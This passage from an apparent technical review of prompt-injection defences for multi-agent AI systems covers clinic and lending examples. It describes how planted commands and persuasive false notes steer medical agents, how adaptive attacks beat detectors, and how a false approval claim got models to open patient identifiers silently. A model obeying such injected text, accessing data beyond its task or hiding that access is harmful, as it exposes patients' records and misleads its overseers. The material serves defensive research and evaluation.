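| Checks on text entering or leaving each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
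| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The checks on text entering and leaving each agent included a classifier trained to tell instructions from data. They cut the success rate of injections in documents and tool results by more than three quarters, but made no difference to injections passed between agents. This fits the fact that agents routinely send each other legitimate instructions. The checks also limited message length, which should have helped against one of the four inter-agent attacks, in which one agent floods another with text. Paul and Nandy don't explain why it didn't.

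The classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. The workflow has 15 messages between agents, so if the errors were independent, about 30% of harmless workflows would contain at least one false alarm.

Few other measurements exist. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an October re-evaluation of published detectors, covers the screening of tool outputs. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed, but none of the four covered the risks of several agents working together. A vendor's detection score for emails or documents is therefore weak evidence of how well its detector works on messages between agents.

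### What a signature proves

Inter-agent injection fell from 31% to 2.8% with signed messages, but a valid signature does not make a message safe. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so a valid one proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. This stops an outsider from posing as the clinic's assistant. In the clinic's chain, however, the assistant did send the request, so its signature would be valid. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) also notes that an authenticated message may still contain malicious instructions.

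Paul and Nandy attribute their result to injected instructions being unable to forge signatures. In their design, receiving agents quarantine unsigned messages, but a signed summary of a malicious email would pass this check. Each message also carries a provenance record listing the agent that wrote it, the task it came from and the earlier contributors. A receiver could use this record to refuse requests that began with a stranger. Paul and Nandy tested signatures and provenance records only together, so their results don't show which of them stopped the attacks. They also fixed the attack texts in advance and used models from 2024.

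The signatures had no effect on injections planted in documents and tool results, which still succeeded 43% of the time. Most attacks would enter the clinic's chain this way.

### Labels that travel with the text

When an agent summarises an email, the summary loses the record of where the text came from. Software can keep that record by labelling the email as outside text and attaching the same label to everything an agent writes after reading it. This is a form of information-flow control, which limits where data may go according to its source.

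*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) reports a test in which one agent read an untrusted instruction and passed it to a second agent with a separate context window. The control software carried the message and its label, and blocked the second agent's attempt at a critical action. This protection doesn't cover messages that bypass the software, such as a paraphrase sent through a side channel. ChatGPT's package service was such a channel, since it was meant to deliver software and users' sessions were supposed to be separate. An organisation that relies on labels has to find every store its agents share, including those nobody thinks of as a way to communicate.

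*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes software that labels what agents do as well as where text came from. It marks steps that read sensitive data or credentials, and steps that can't be undone, such as sending data outside. It holds the irreversible steps until it has pieced together the whole workflow, then applies fixed rules. At the clinic, the billing agent's lookup and the assistant's outgoing email would each look normal, but the software would connect them and stop the email unless the task required it and the recipient was authorised.

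Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, but raised the false positive rate from 0.8%–2.2% to 4.6%–7.2%. It added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. When Dai and colleagues reworded the requests with known jailbreaking techniques, between 19% and 32% of them succeeded.

Only one of the four benchmarks centres on prompt injection, where the rate fell from 71.8% to 11.8%. The others test harmful requests, risky code and misuse of web agents. The rules are fixed, but a language model assigns some of the labels, so an attack could pass if it causes the model to mislabel a step. The workflows were also short, with three to ten steps.

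Lee and Tiwari tested putting the sending agent's name in front of each message as a defence against their self-copying attack. On its own, this lowered the attack's success by only 5%. It worked much better alongside other prompt-based defences, and one combination stopped every attack. However, these attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

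Few organisations can buy trust labelling yet. The May 2026 review *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found trust-labelling designs in eight academic papers but in none of the production systems or plugins it covered. It also notes that labels which follow data through every operation often spread too far. Much of the clinic's billing work begins with outside text, such as insurers' letters, so blocking everything labelled "outside" would halt that work. The clinic would have to decide which actions outside text may trigger. It might allow looking up one claim's status, for example, but not sending records to an address the clinic has never used.

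### Narrower hand-overs

The clinic can also limit what an agent can pass on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, lists structured hand-overs as a basic control. The billing agent might accept only a claim number and a request type from a fixed list, which would leave no room for an injected sentence. An attacker could still get the assistant to submit a real claim number for a false reason, so the software has to check the request itself. Staff would also lose the explanatory notes that sometimes make a claim easier to settle.

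The framework also describes agents that handle placeholders instead of real data. The billing agent would return a placeholder for the claim history, and a separate, trusted program would insert the actual records only when sending them to an approved recipient. An assistant steered by an injection could then email a stranger only placeholders.

Permissions could also be passed along with the request. In the ServiceNow test, the agents used the rights of the administrator who started the interaction, so passing on the user's identity would not have helped. Each action has to be limited by the rights of whoever wrote the text that prompted it, and someone who emails the clinic has no right to any record. The software can apply that limit only if a label identifies the author.

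In Paul and Nandy's tests, limiting which tools each agent could use stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Inter-agent injection stayed at 31%, because an attacker can still get an agent to misuse the tools it is allowed. Monitoring for unusual message patterns was most effective against attacks on the orchestrator, which tend to send work to the wrong agent. It was less effective against injections passed between agents, and it would probably miss the clinic's chain, since the assistant requests records from the billing agent every day. Only the email's new recipient is unusual, so the outgoing email is the best place to require a person's approval.

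## Injected statements that give no instruction

A person who approves every outgoing email can stop the clinic's records from reaching a stranger, but has nothing to approve when an injection only changes what the assistant recommends. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) gives the example of a newborn exposed to HIV. A system of cooperating medical agents recommends zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection. After the researchers add one note to the record saying that specialists agree on reassurance and follow-up, the system recommends reassurance instead.

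This is persuasive injection, text that argues for a false conclusion without giving the model a command. The note does not address the model or mention its instructions, and clinicians write sentences like it every day, so a detector that looks for commands misses it. Restricting an agent's tools does little to stop such text from changing the model's answer, as Kearns's redesign showed. Some attackers combine persuasion with a request, as in ReLeak, where the text posed as a business requirement.

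### How a false claim gets its force

A false claim can arrive by any of the four routes. The Korean team added invented meta-analyses to a patient's chat message, and PoisonedRAG planted false facts in a library. An outsider could put a false claim of consensus in a referral letter, and an assistant could then copy it into a summary for another agent.

The apparent source of a false claim affects how often it misleads a model. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 11 configurations on 10,932 medical questions. Adding one false sentence in support of a wrong answer lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models switched to a wrong answer on 51.5% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The rate was 69.5% when the sentence imitated a guideline or other clinical document, 65.2% when it was a plain statement, and 18.5% when it was a patient's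 own belief. Invented exceptions to a rule and altered thresholds worked better than irrelevant but striking details.

Stronger models did not reliably resist injected statements. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 with moderate reasoning and 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning, although Gemini was more accurate without an attack. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 slightly and made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite considerably worse. A warning that the added context might be false lowered the rate by only 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models that received it.

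A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 cases in which models received false claims. In 34 of them, the model accepted the claim and gave a wrong answer that could cause serious harm.

Accuracy returned to 70.5% when the input contained a true statement supporting the right answer as well as false ones supporting all the others, though 18.7% of the originally correct answers still became wrong. Genuine passages weakened PoisonedRAG's attack in a similar way.

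Agents use similar tactics on each other. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an agent trying to persuade another to approve a decision appealed to authority in 87% of transcripts. That figure does not measure how often the appeal worked.

### Teams of agents that read the same record

Medical multi-agent systems are built to provide a second opinion, which should help against a false note. Sakib and colleagues tested two of these systems with Qwen and Llama models and compared them with single models. MDAgents rates the complexity of a case and gives it to one clinician agent or to a team. MedAgents has specialist agents discuss each case until they agree.

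Most of the tests used 591 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. Each of eight attacks added one passage to the end of the record in favour of a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two attacks commanded the model, by dictating an answer or assigning it a new persona. The other six were persuasive:

- an invented study
- a report of expert consensus
- an imitation of an alert from decision-support software
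- a self-described specialist's opinion
- a claim that the answer follows logically from the case
- a smooth transition from the case to the false conclusion

An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer to the one the attacker wanted. Averaged over the eight attacks, the success rate with Llama was higher against the multi-agent system MDAgents (61%) than against the model alone (52%). With Qwen, the rate was lower against the multi-agent systems, at 27% for MDAgents and 22% for MedAgents, compared with 29% for the single model.

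Discussion can correct an error when some agents disagree, but here every agent read the same record, including the injected passage. Without an attack, most agents in an MDAgents team running on Llama agreed on a wrong answer in about one record in five. With an attack, they did so in almost two thirds of records, nearly always on the attacker's answer. An investigator who treated the agents' agreement as independent confirmation would be misled.

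### What three detectors caught

Sakib and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2, DataSentinel and PromptArmor against the same attacks. PromptArmor uses a language model to find injected text and then deletes it. With the other two, a flagged record gets no answer. The table shows the average success rate of the eight attacks on MedQA. The last row shows the researchers' own defence, which checks judgments against findings.

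| Defence | Qwen alone | MDAgents, Qwen | MedAgents, Qwen | Llama alone | MDAgents, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 26.8% | 21.7% | 52.2% | 60.9% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 18.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | 18.7% | 18.3% | 13.4% | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor | 14.3% | 15.0% | 9.9% | 17.7% | 23.9% |
| Check against findings | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

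The detectors seem to stop a third to two thirds of the attacks, but averaging the MDAgents results separately for the two commands and the six persuasive passages gives a different result.

| Defence | Commands, Qwen | Persuasion, Qwen | Commands, Llama | Persuasion, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 25% | 98% | 48% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 48% |
| DataSentinel | 8% | 22% | 14% | 45% |
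| PromptArmor | 2% | 20% | 2% | 31% |
| Check against findings | 5% | 3% | 15% | 5% |

PromptGuard 2 stopped every command but did not change the success rate of any of the six persuasive attacks in any system. Its apparent improvement in the first table comes entirely from stopping the two commands, so a test set with more persuasive passages would have given it a worse score. DataSentinel roughly halved the logical argument's success rate but had no effect on the invented study or the consensus note.

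PromptArmor nearly eliminated the effect of the self-described specialist but did much less against the consensus note. With the best existing defence for each system, that note still changed 31% of MDAgents' correct answers with Qwen and 44% with Llama, compared with 38% and 53% without a defence. PromptArmor flagged none of the false passages in the tests based on *MedMisBench* and MPIB, the other two benchmarks in the study.

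### Asking the same model separately

When a system had followed an injection, Sakib and colleagues asked a model from the same family to judge the injected passage against the patient's findings. The model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of those cases. It usually had enough medical knowledge to recognise that the passage was unsupported, but did not apply that knowledge when deciding from the whole record.

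Their defence turns this into a routine check. It borrows from SOAP notes, a standard format in which clinicians record what a patient reported and what they themselves measured separately from their assessment and plan.

1. A small language model labels each sentence in the record as an observation, such as a symptom or test result, or an interpretation, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction. The false consensus note about the newborn is an interpretation. So is the true statement that a detectable viral load puts the baby at high risk.
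2. A larger model reads the interpretations and the system's answer. If no interpretation supports the answer or rules out an alternative, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model judges each interpretation from the observations and its own medical knowledge. It does not receive the system's answer, and its prompt tells it to disregard who supposedly made a claim. The statement about viral load passes, and the consensus note fails.
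4. The software removes the interpretations that failed, and the system answers again. MDAgents goes back to recommending zidovudine.

Separating the sentences prevents the injected text from being used as evidence for itself. In a smaller test without that step, the consensus note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases, compared with 10% with the full defence.

The check reduced attack success to 4–7% on MedQA, and from 16–43% to at most 5.4% on the *MedMisBench* questions. On MPIB, it reduced the share of answers that a judge model rated as harmful from 27–33% to 12–20%. MPIB asks for free-text recommendations, which are closer to what a clinic's assistant writes than multiple-choice answers are.

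The check was less effective than PromptGuard 2 against commands, but PromptGuard 2 has no effect on persuasion. A clinic could therefore reasonably run both, although the researchers did not test that combination.

### What the check gets wrong

Most failures happen in step 3, the checker. Averaged over the tests, the first model correctly labelled the injected text as an interpretation in 97% of the records where the attack had worked, and the second step passed on 96% of those records. The checker then rejected the injected text in 87% of them.

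The check also removes true statements. When Sakib and colleagues added a true consensus note to MedQA records, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen rose from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the check running. On the hardest *MedMisBench* questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the check lowered it to 52%.

These losses fall mainly on questions the model cannot answer by itself, because it keeps a judgment only if it can confirm that judgment. A specialist's letter is most useful to a clinic in those cases, but the check could discard the letter's advice because it goes beyond what the model knows. Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checker access to trusted clinical sources, which would bring back the risk of a poisoned library.

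The defence intervened in about 1% of records without injected text and changed 0.2% of the correct answers. These rates are small, but attacks may be much rarer. On MedQA, the defence lowered attack success by 18 to 54 percentage points, depending on the system. If a wrongly changed answer and a successful attack are equally harmful, the defence prevents more harm than it causes only when at least roughly one record in 90 to 270 contains an injection. A clinic with fewer attacks could instead show a clinician the sentences that failed the check and leave the answer unchanged.

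The check costs about $2 per 1,000 records at public prices and needs no training, but those records were exam questions. The first step makes one model call per sentence, so a patient chart of several hundred pages would cost far more. The chart's copied and contradictory notes would also make the sorting harder.

### Attackers who know about the check

Sakib and colleagues wrote three attacks against their own defence, one for each of its first three steps. One presents a recommendation as a finding, one argues against the other answers without naming the one the attacker wants, and one claims that somebody has already verified the recommendation. In 100 cases with Qwen, these attacks succeeded 19% to 52% of the time without the defence and 3% to 14% with it.

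Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker could revise them. Another language model rewrote the injected text up to five times after seeing the system's final answer, and an attack counted as successful if any version worked. These attacks succeeded in 54% to 84% of cases without the defence and in 27% to 35% with it. They might succeed even more often if the attacker also had access to the models that run the check.

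The main tests used open models, so commercial products may respond differently.

### Prompt injection or a data problem

Researchers disagree about whether persuasive text is prompt injection. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) defines an attack narrowly, as an instruction injected into the data. The default rules of AgentWatcher, a detector by Wang and colleagues, likewise list mostly commands, requests and attempts to take control. When the team had a model write alternative rules, one of them covered "misleading context", so the same detector can use a broader definition. But the default rules exempt content from a source the user named, so they would let through a false claim in a referral letter that a doctor had asked about.

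The definition also determines what researchers test. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for evaluating attacks and defences, generates injected text using a prompt that requires the text to contain a direct instruction. A detector's high score on such text does not show how it handles a false consensus.

Sakib and colleagues define prompt injection as text an attacker inserts to change a system's output, whether by instruction or persuasion. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes a theoretical case for a broad definition, based on contextual integrity. This is the idea that a flow of information is appropriate only if it follows the norms of its setting, including norms about who may send it and under what conditions. On that view, a stranger's note posing as a specialist's opinion is a violation even if it is politely worded.

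OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* falls between the two positions. It defines the attack as a third party misleading the model with "malicious instructions", but also gives the example of an email whose misinformation tricks an agent into sharing bank statements.

If persuasive text counts as prompt injection, the company that runs the AI system and its detector vendor would have to look for it, include it in their tests and investigate a false note as an attack. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI doubts that filters can do this, because recognising a well-developed attack becomes the same problem as "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. It recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do, as a shop limits the refunds a customer service worker may give.

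That approach works well for emails and payments. It is harder to apply when the recommendation itself causes the harm, though a clinic could require a clinician to confirm any advice to withhold a treatment.

If persuasive text is a data integrity problem, whoever keeps the records is responsible for handling it, such as the laboratory, the guideline editor or the medical records office. Their usual controls check for unauthorized changes, so a false letter passes if it arrives through the normal channel and is not altered afterwards. Record keepers have also relied on a doctor to judge the contents of a letter, and that safeguard is lost when software acts on the letter before a doctor reads it.

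Each team could therefore assume that the other is checking. A workable way to divide the checks is to separate judgments from findings. The organisation running the AI system can compare a diagnosis or recommendation with the rest of the chart, as Sakib and colleagues do. It cannot reliably check an invented laboratory value this way, because that value is part of the evidence. Sakib and colleagues exclude altered findings from their defence and say that the source of the data has to check them.

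### False values in credit and identity checks

In lending, most of the input is factual data, such as an income, an account balance or a date of birth. An attacker may need to change only one number, and a false number can pass even the extraction stage that Guda and colleagues put in front of their model.

Guda and colleagues propose an audit test that compares the factors behind a decision with the factors the lender's policy calls for. Suppose a policy requires a monthly income of $5,000 and an applicant earns $3,200. If injected text makes the agent approve the application because of the applicant's employer, the factors do not match the policy and the test flags the case. If the income field falsely shows $6,200, the agent applies the policy correctly to a false number, so the factors match and the test does not flag the case. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that the test misses injections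 consistent with the policy.

The agent in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) has a similar weakness. It checks an application against one rule at a time and justifies each verdict with evidence from the application. It can report that information is missing or that a person must review the rule, but a false income of $6,200 is present and easy to compare with the threshold, so the agent would report compliance and cite that figure as evidence.

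Human reviewers may not catch forged documents either. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, used AI coding agents to change the names, addresses and identifiers in 47 genuine financial documents, producing 134 forged files. Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing reviewed them without knowing about the forgery. They cited something the editing had changed in only 14 of their 132 judgements. All 14 concerned mismatched identifiers, such as two different account numbers, and no complaint about a document's appearance identified a real edit.

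The study is small and included no genuine files, and its authors are affiliated with or worked with a company that sells fraud detection. The amounts, dates and balances in the files were unchanged, so the study does not measure whether reviewers notice a false income. But it suggests that comparing documents with each other is more useful than inspecting each one. Reviewers caught 9 of the 23 files with a mismatch inside a document, but 5 of the 78 where the mismatch was only between documents. Software can make that comparison between documents for every application.

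An attacker who keeps all the documents consistent would pass that comparison too, so the lender needs to get the value from a source the applicant does not control. *Pramana* (2026), a protocol for verifying agents' claims, shows how an underwriting agent could record where each value came from, which rule it applied and which policy passage supports the rule. An examiner can later rerun the checks against those sources. But if the recorded source is the applicant's forged statement, the check will confirm the forged number.

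The record must therefore point to the employer's payroll provider, the bank or a credit bureau. A clinic can protect its findings the same way by having the software fetch a potassium result from the laboratory's system instead of reading it in a letter.

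## Detection by tool calls, access records and outgoing data

An injection may read like a medical order, a business request or a plain fact, but an attacker who wants the clinic's records must still get the assistant to open them and send them somewhere. A detector can ignore the wording and watch for those actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to do so, citing tests in which researchers tuned their attacks to twelve published defences, all of which worked on the text or inside the model. Most of the twelve were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the tuned attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

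### Comparing each tool call with the task

Software can hold each tool call an agent proposes until a check has approved it.

1. The software records the task, such as a receptionist's request to summarise unanswered mail.
2. The model proposes a call, for example to look up a patient's chart.
3. A checker receives the task, the tool's name and the values the model has filled in, such as a patient number, and decides whether the task needs the call.
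4. The software runs the call, refuses it or asks a person, and logs the outcome.

A refusal at step 4 comes before the chart opens, so the clinic has no unauthorised access to report.

The crudest check is a list of permitted tools. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, used AgentDojo to test a version in which a language model chose the list for each task. With GPT-4o as the agent, the average attack success rate fell from 16.1% to 2.3%, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 80% to 66%. With o3-mini and Llama 3.3, no attack succeeded, mainly because the lists left out tools the agents needed, and the agents completed only 4% of their tasks. An attacker can also misuse the permitted tools, as in Paul and Nandy's tests.

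Finer rules also cover the values in each call. For example, a clinic could allow email only to addresses in its own directory. In a system called Progent, a language model writes such rules for each task and updates them as results come in, and ordinary software enforces them. In its developers' tests, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model on three of AgentDojo's four applications. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack meant to trick the rule-writing model into permitting the malicious call. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but that may be because its softer wording made the agent less likely to obey. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack also fell from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

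### Records opened but never mentioned

In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee and colleagues ran 374,000 trials to measure how often medical agents open identifiers they do not need. They created 100 synthetic patients and replaced each identifier, such as a name or phone number, with a canary. Five models worked with three tools, one of which returned ten identifiers. The other two returned clinical details and laboratory results without identifiers. Five of the nine tasks were clinical questions, such as staging kidney disease, that needed no identifiers. The other four asked for an identifier, such as a patient's contact details.

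The system prompt set one of four policy levels:

- an order to gather everything with every tool, as a worst case
- no policy
- an instruction to open identifiers only when strictly necessary
- a formal policy that made the identifier tool restricted

The user's message framed the task in one of seven ways: a plain request, a claim to be a senior auditor, a demand for a technical record format, an emergency, an order to ignore privacy rules, an order to fetch the full record first, or a false claim that somebody had approved every tool call.

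The model first chose its tools and then wrote its answer from the results. Lee and colleagues counted an access as silent if the model called the identifier tool but no canary appeared in the answer. The table covers the clinical questions, none of which required the identifier tool. The middle columns average the three levels other than the worst case.

| Model | Unneeded calls | Silent access | Silent access, strictest policy |
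|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the strictest policy, 48% to 93% of the three weaker models' calls to the identifier tool left no trace in the answer, so an audit of the answers alone would have missed them.

The false claim of approval worked best. It got the weaker models to open identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials across the three ordinary levels, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a plain request. Under the strictest policy, the remaining silent access came almost entirely from this claim and from orders to ignore the rules.

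Claude Opus 4.8 made no unneeded calls at any level, but when told to open identifiers only if strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4% of the calls its tasks required. A receptionist who needed a patient's phone number would sometimes not get it. A clinic therefore has to measure both unneeded and skipped calls, as it would measure both kinds of error in a text detector.

Opening identifiers did not clearly improve the weaker models' clinical answers, so blocking unneeded calls should do little harm to those answers. To test such blocking, Lee and colleagues took 5,188 calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy and passed each call to three checkers. None of the checkers received the identifiers themselves.

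| Checker | Silent access | Unneeded calls allowed | Needed calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging its own calls | 0.02% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Fixed rule for each type of task | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The starting rate is higher than DeepSeek's 2.2% in the first table because this test used five wordings of the requests and left out two of the milder framings.

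These are best-case results. The checkers received the same definition of need that the researchers used to label the tasks, so the fixed rule could not be wrong. The tests covered only what users typed, with nothing planted in charts, emails or libraries, and no agent tried again after a refusal. Real charts are also harder, because names appear throughout clinicians' notes and a clinic cannot put all identifiers behind one tool.

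Comparing a tool call with the task can show that the task needs the data, but not that the user is entitled to it. If a patient asks for her neighbour's phone number, the task needs that number, so the clinic must separately check whether she may have it. The check has the same limit when one agent gives another its task. The billing agent's task is whatever the assistant asked for, so a lookup that began with a stranger's email still matches it. Comparing calls with the task works best against indirect injection and retrieval poisoning, where an innocent user wrote the request and the attacker could not change it.

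A clinic that can't hold tool calls could run the comparison on its access log instead, provided the log records the task behind each lookup. That would find unneeded access only after it happened.

### Running the task again without the user's request

Software can also test whether an action depends on the user's request at all. When a receptionist asks for a summary of the mail, the assistant's next step should follow from her request. After a successful injection, it follows from the planted text instead. Leaving out the agent's earlier actions, Zhu and colleagues express this as

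Pr[next action | user's task, tool results] ≈ Pr[next action | tool results].

Their detector, MELON, checks for it by running the agent twice.

1. The agent works normally and proposes a tool call.
2. The software gives the same model everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the receptionist's request with a neutral one, to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
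3. It saves every call from this second run. With no real task to do first, the second run may reach the injected instruction several steps earlier than the normal one.
4. It converts the calls from both runs into embeddings and stops the agent if the proposed call closely resembles a saved one. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the text.

If a planted email instructs the assistant to send charts to a stranger, both runs should propose an email to the same address, and the software stops the agent before it sends anything. If the assistant ignores the instruction in the normal run, that run contains no matching call, and the receptionist gets her summary. MELON then raises no alert, although the clinic could log the second run's call as evidence of an attempt.

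On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%. Against the strongest of the four attacks tested, it cut the rate from 51% to about 1%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 80% to 68%. The second run roughly doubles model costs, but it can happen at the same time as the first.

MELON wrongly stopped 9.28% of harmless tasks. In every case the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues consider such tasks real security risks. At a clinic they would often be normal work, because a receptionist who asks the assistant to deal with the laboratory's emailed requests wants it to act on them.

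Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON. In 48 of them, the attack achieved its aim through the assistant's reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. In ten, the agent already had information that the second run fetched again, so the calls did not match. In the other eight, the model invented information or called a tool that did not exist.

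They also derive a guarantee for a version that uses n different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. The chance of missing an attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²),

where θ is the alarm threshold and μ the average score that attacks get. With θ = 0.5, μ = 0.7 and n = 100, this is about 0.03%. The bound assumes that the repeated runs make independent errors and that attacks score above the threshold on average. An attack that works through the reply alone would score low every time, so adding runs would not help, and a hundred extra runs per step would be expensive.

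MELON suits indirect injection, including instructions planted in a library if the software replays the search results in the second run. It can't detect direct injection, because the second run hides the user's request, which contains the attacker's words. Between agents, the result depends on where the software puts the message. If the assistant's request to the billing agent arrives as a user's message, the second run omits it, so MELON would miss an injected request. If the request arrives as a tool result, the second run carries out genuine requests too, and MELON would stop them. MELON would also miss false facts in any of these places, because they contain no instruction for the second run to follow.

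### Labelling data by source and reader

Software that tracks where each piece of data came from can enforce rules without judging whether a tool call looks suspicious. CaMeL, a 2025 design, builds on a two-model pattern by the programmer Simon Willison. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains, one model can call tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

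Suppose a doctor asks the clinic's assistant to summarise an insurer's latest letter and send the summary to the billing office.

1. The first model reads only the doctor's request and writes a short program that finds the letter, has it summarised and sends the summary to the billing office.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and passes the letter to the second model for the summary.
3. The software labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
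4. Before each tool call, fixed rules check the labels.

An instruction hidden in the letter can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that emails charts to a stranger, because the first model wrote the program before the letter was read. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much text as the undefended agent.

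Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, shows how labels combine. Text drawn from two sources counts as untrusted if either source is. Only people who may read both sources may read the combination. If the doctor, the billing office and the patient may read a chart, and the billing office and the insurer may read a letter, then

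readers(summary of both) = {doctor, billing, patient} ∩ {billing, insurer} = {billing}.

The software would refuse to send this summary to the insurer, whatever the letter asked for.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a remedy for labels that spread too far, which FIDES also uses. The software stores the untrusted text under a name, and the main model works only with that name. If the main model needs a fact from the text, a second model without tools extracts it in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected sentence.

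With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent. When Costa and colleagues switched the rules off, attacks worked again.

CaMeL and FIDES treat what the user types as trusted, so their checks on the source of instructions do not stop direct injection. Rules about who may receive data can stop it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the software registers each private record beforehand with its owner and permitted recipients, then checks every outgoing call against that list. The check does not rely on the model to judge whether a disclosure is allowed, so it still applies if an attacker convinces the model that the disclosure is routine. To stop a patient from talking the assistant into showing her a neighbour's chart, the clinic would have to treat the chat reply as an outgoing call too.

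A check on recipients can cover disclosures by all four routes, and it is more precise than a network rule. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an organisation permits email, an injected prompt can send sensitive data in a plausible message. A check on where the data came from can block that message while letting ordinary mail through.

Narisetty and colleagues describe several ways labelling can fail. The first label may be wrong, for example when a user pastes in text from a malicious page. In the deployed form of FIDES, data without a label counts as trusted. A clinic would probably label its own guideline library as trusted, so any poisoned passage in it would be labelled trusted too.

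Some tasks also require the agent to act on outside text, for example by adding an appointment to the calendar if an email proposes one. Current systems ask the user to approve the action, but users who approve many harmless actions stop reading the requests.

An agent's actions can also reveal a secret that never appears in a message. If a program emails a reminder only to patients with a positive test, anyone who learns that a patient got the reminder knows the result. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks through such side channels in CaMeL itself.

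Most published results for these systems come from tests on fixed sets of attacks, which also made the twelve text-based defences look strong. Fixed rules should be harder to beat than a classifier because the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions, but few researchers have tested this with attackers who adapt.

### Scanning outgoing data for identifiers and canaries

The software can also inspect outgoing data in chat replies, emails, web addresses and files. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared scanners on 1,000 passages from agents' work.

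| Scanner | Leaks found | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries only | 8% | 0% |
| Canaries and patterns, such as the format of a card number | 18% | 0.2% |
| Canaries, patterns and a judge model | 93% | 4.8% |

Canaries and patterns found few leaks because agents usually reword what they disclose. For example, a sentence about a patient's failing kidneys contains no number for a pattern to match. The judge model detects such sentences, but it would raise about 24 false alarms a day at a clinic that sent 500 harmless replies a day. It would also flag most genuine replies to doctors unless it had a record of which patients' details each doctor may receive.

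Canaries rarely raise false alarms, so they are most useful as tripwires. The clinic could add a fake patient whose chart no real task requires. An injection that searched every chart would open this one too, which would raise an alarm even if no data left the clinic. An injection aimed at one neighbour's chart would not trigger the alarm. Staff would have to exempt routine searches that cover every patient, such as those for monthly statistics.

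Where a scanner is placed matters as much as how accurate it is. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested five models on 1,000 scenarios, half of them without an attack, from healthcare, finance, law and company administration. They counted a leak when an agent passed on a field the task did not require. In multi-agent systems, the final answer contained a leak in 27.2% of runs, and the messages between agents contained one in 68.8%. A leak appeared in the answer, the messages or the shared memory in 68.9% of runs.

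El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that auditing only final answers misses 41.7% of violations. That figure is a share of all runs: the 68.9% that leaked anywhere minus the 27.2% that leaked in the final answer. Such an audit would miss about three fifths of the runs that leaked. Most of these leaks stayed inside the system, where they may breach the minimum necessary standard even though no outsider sees the data. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may share less.

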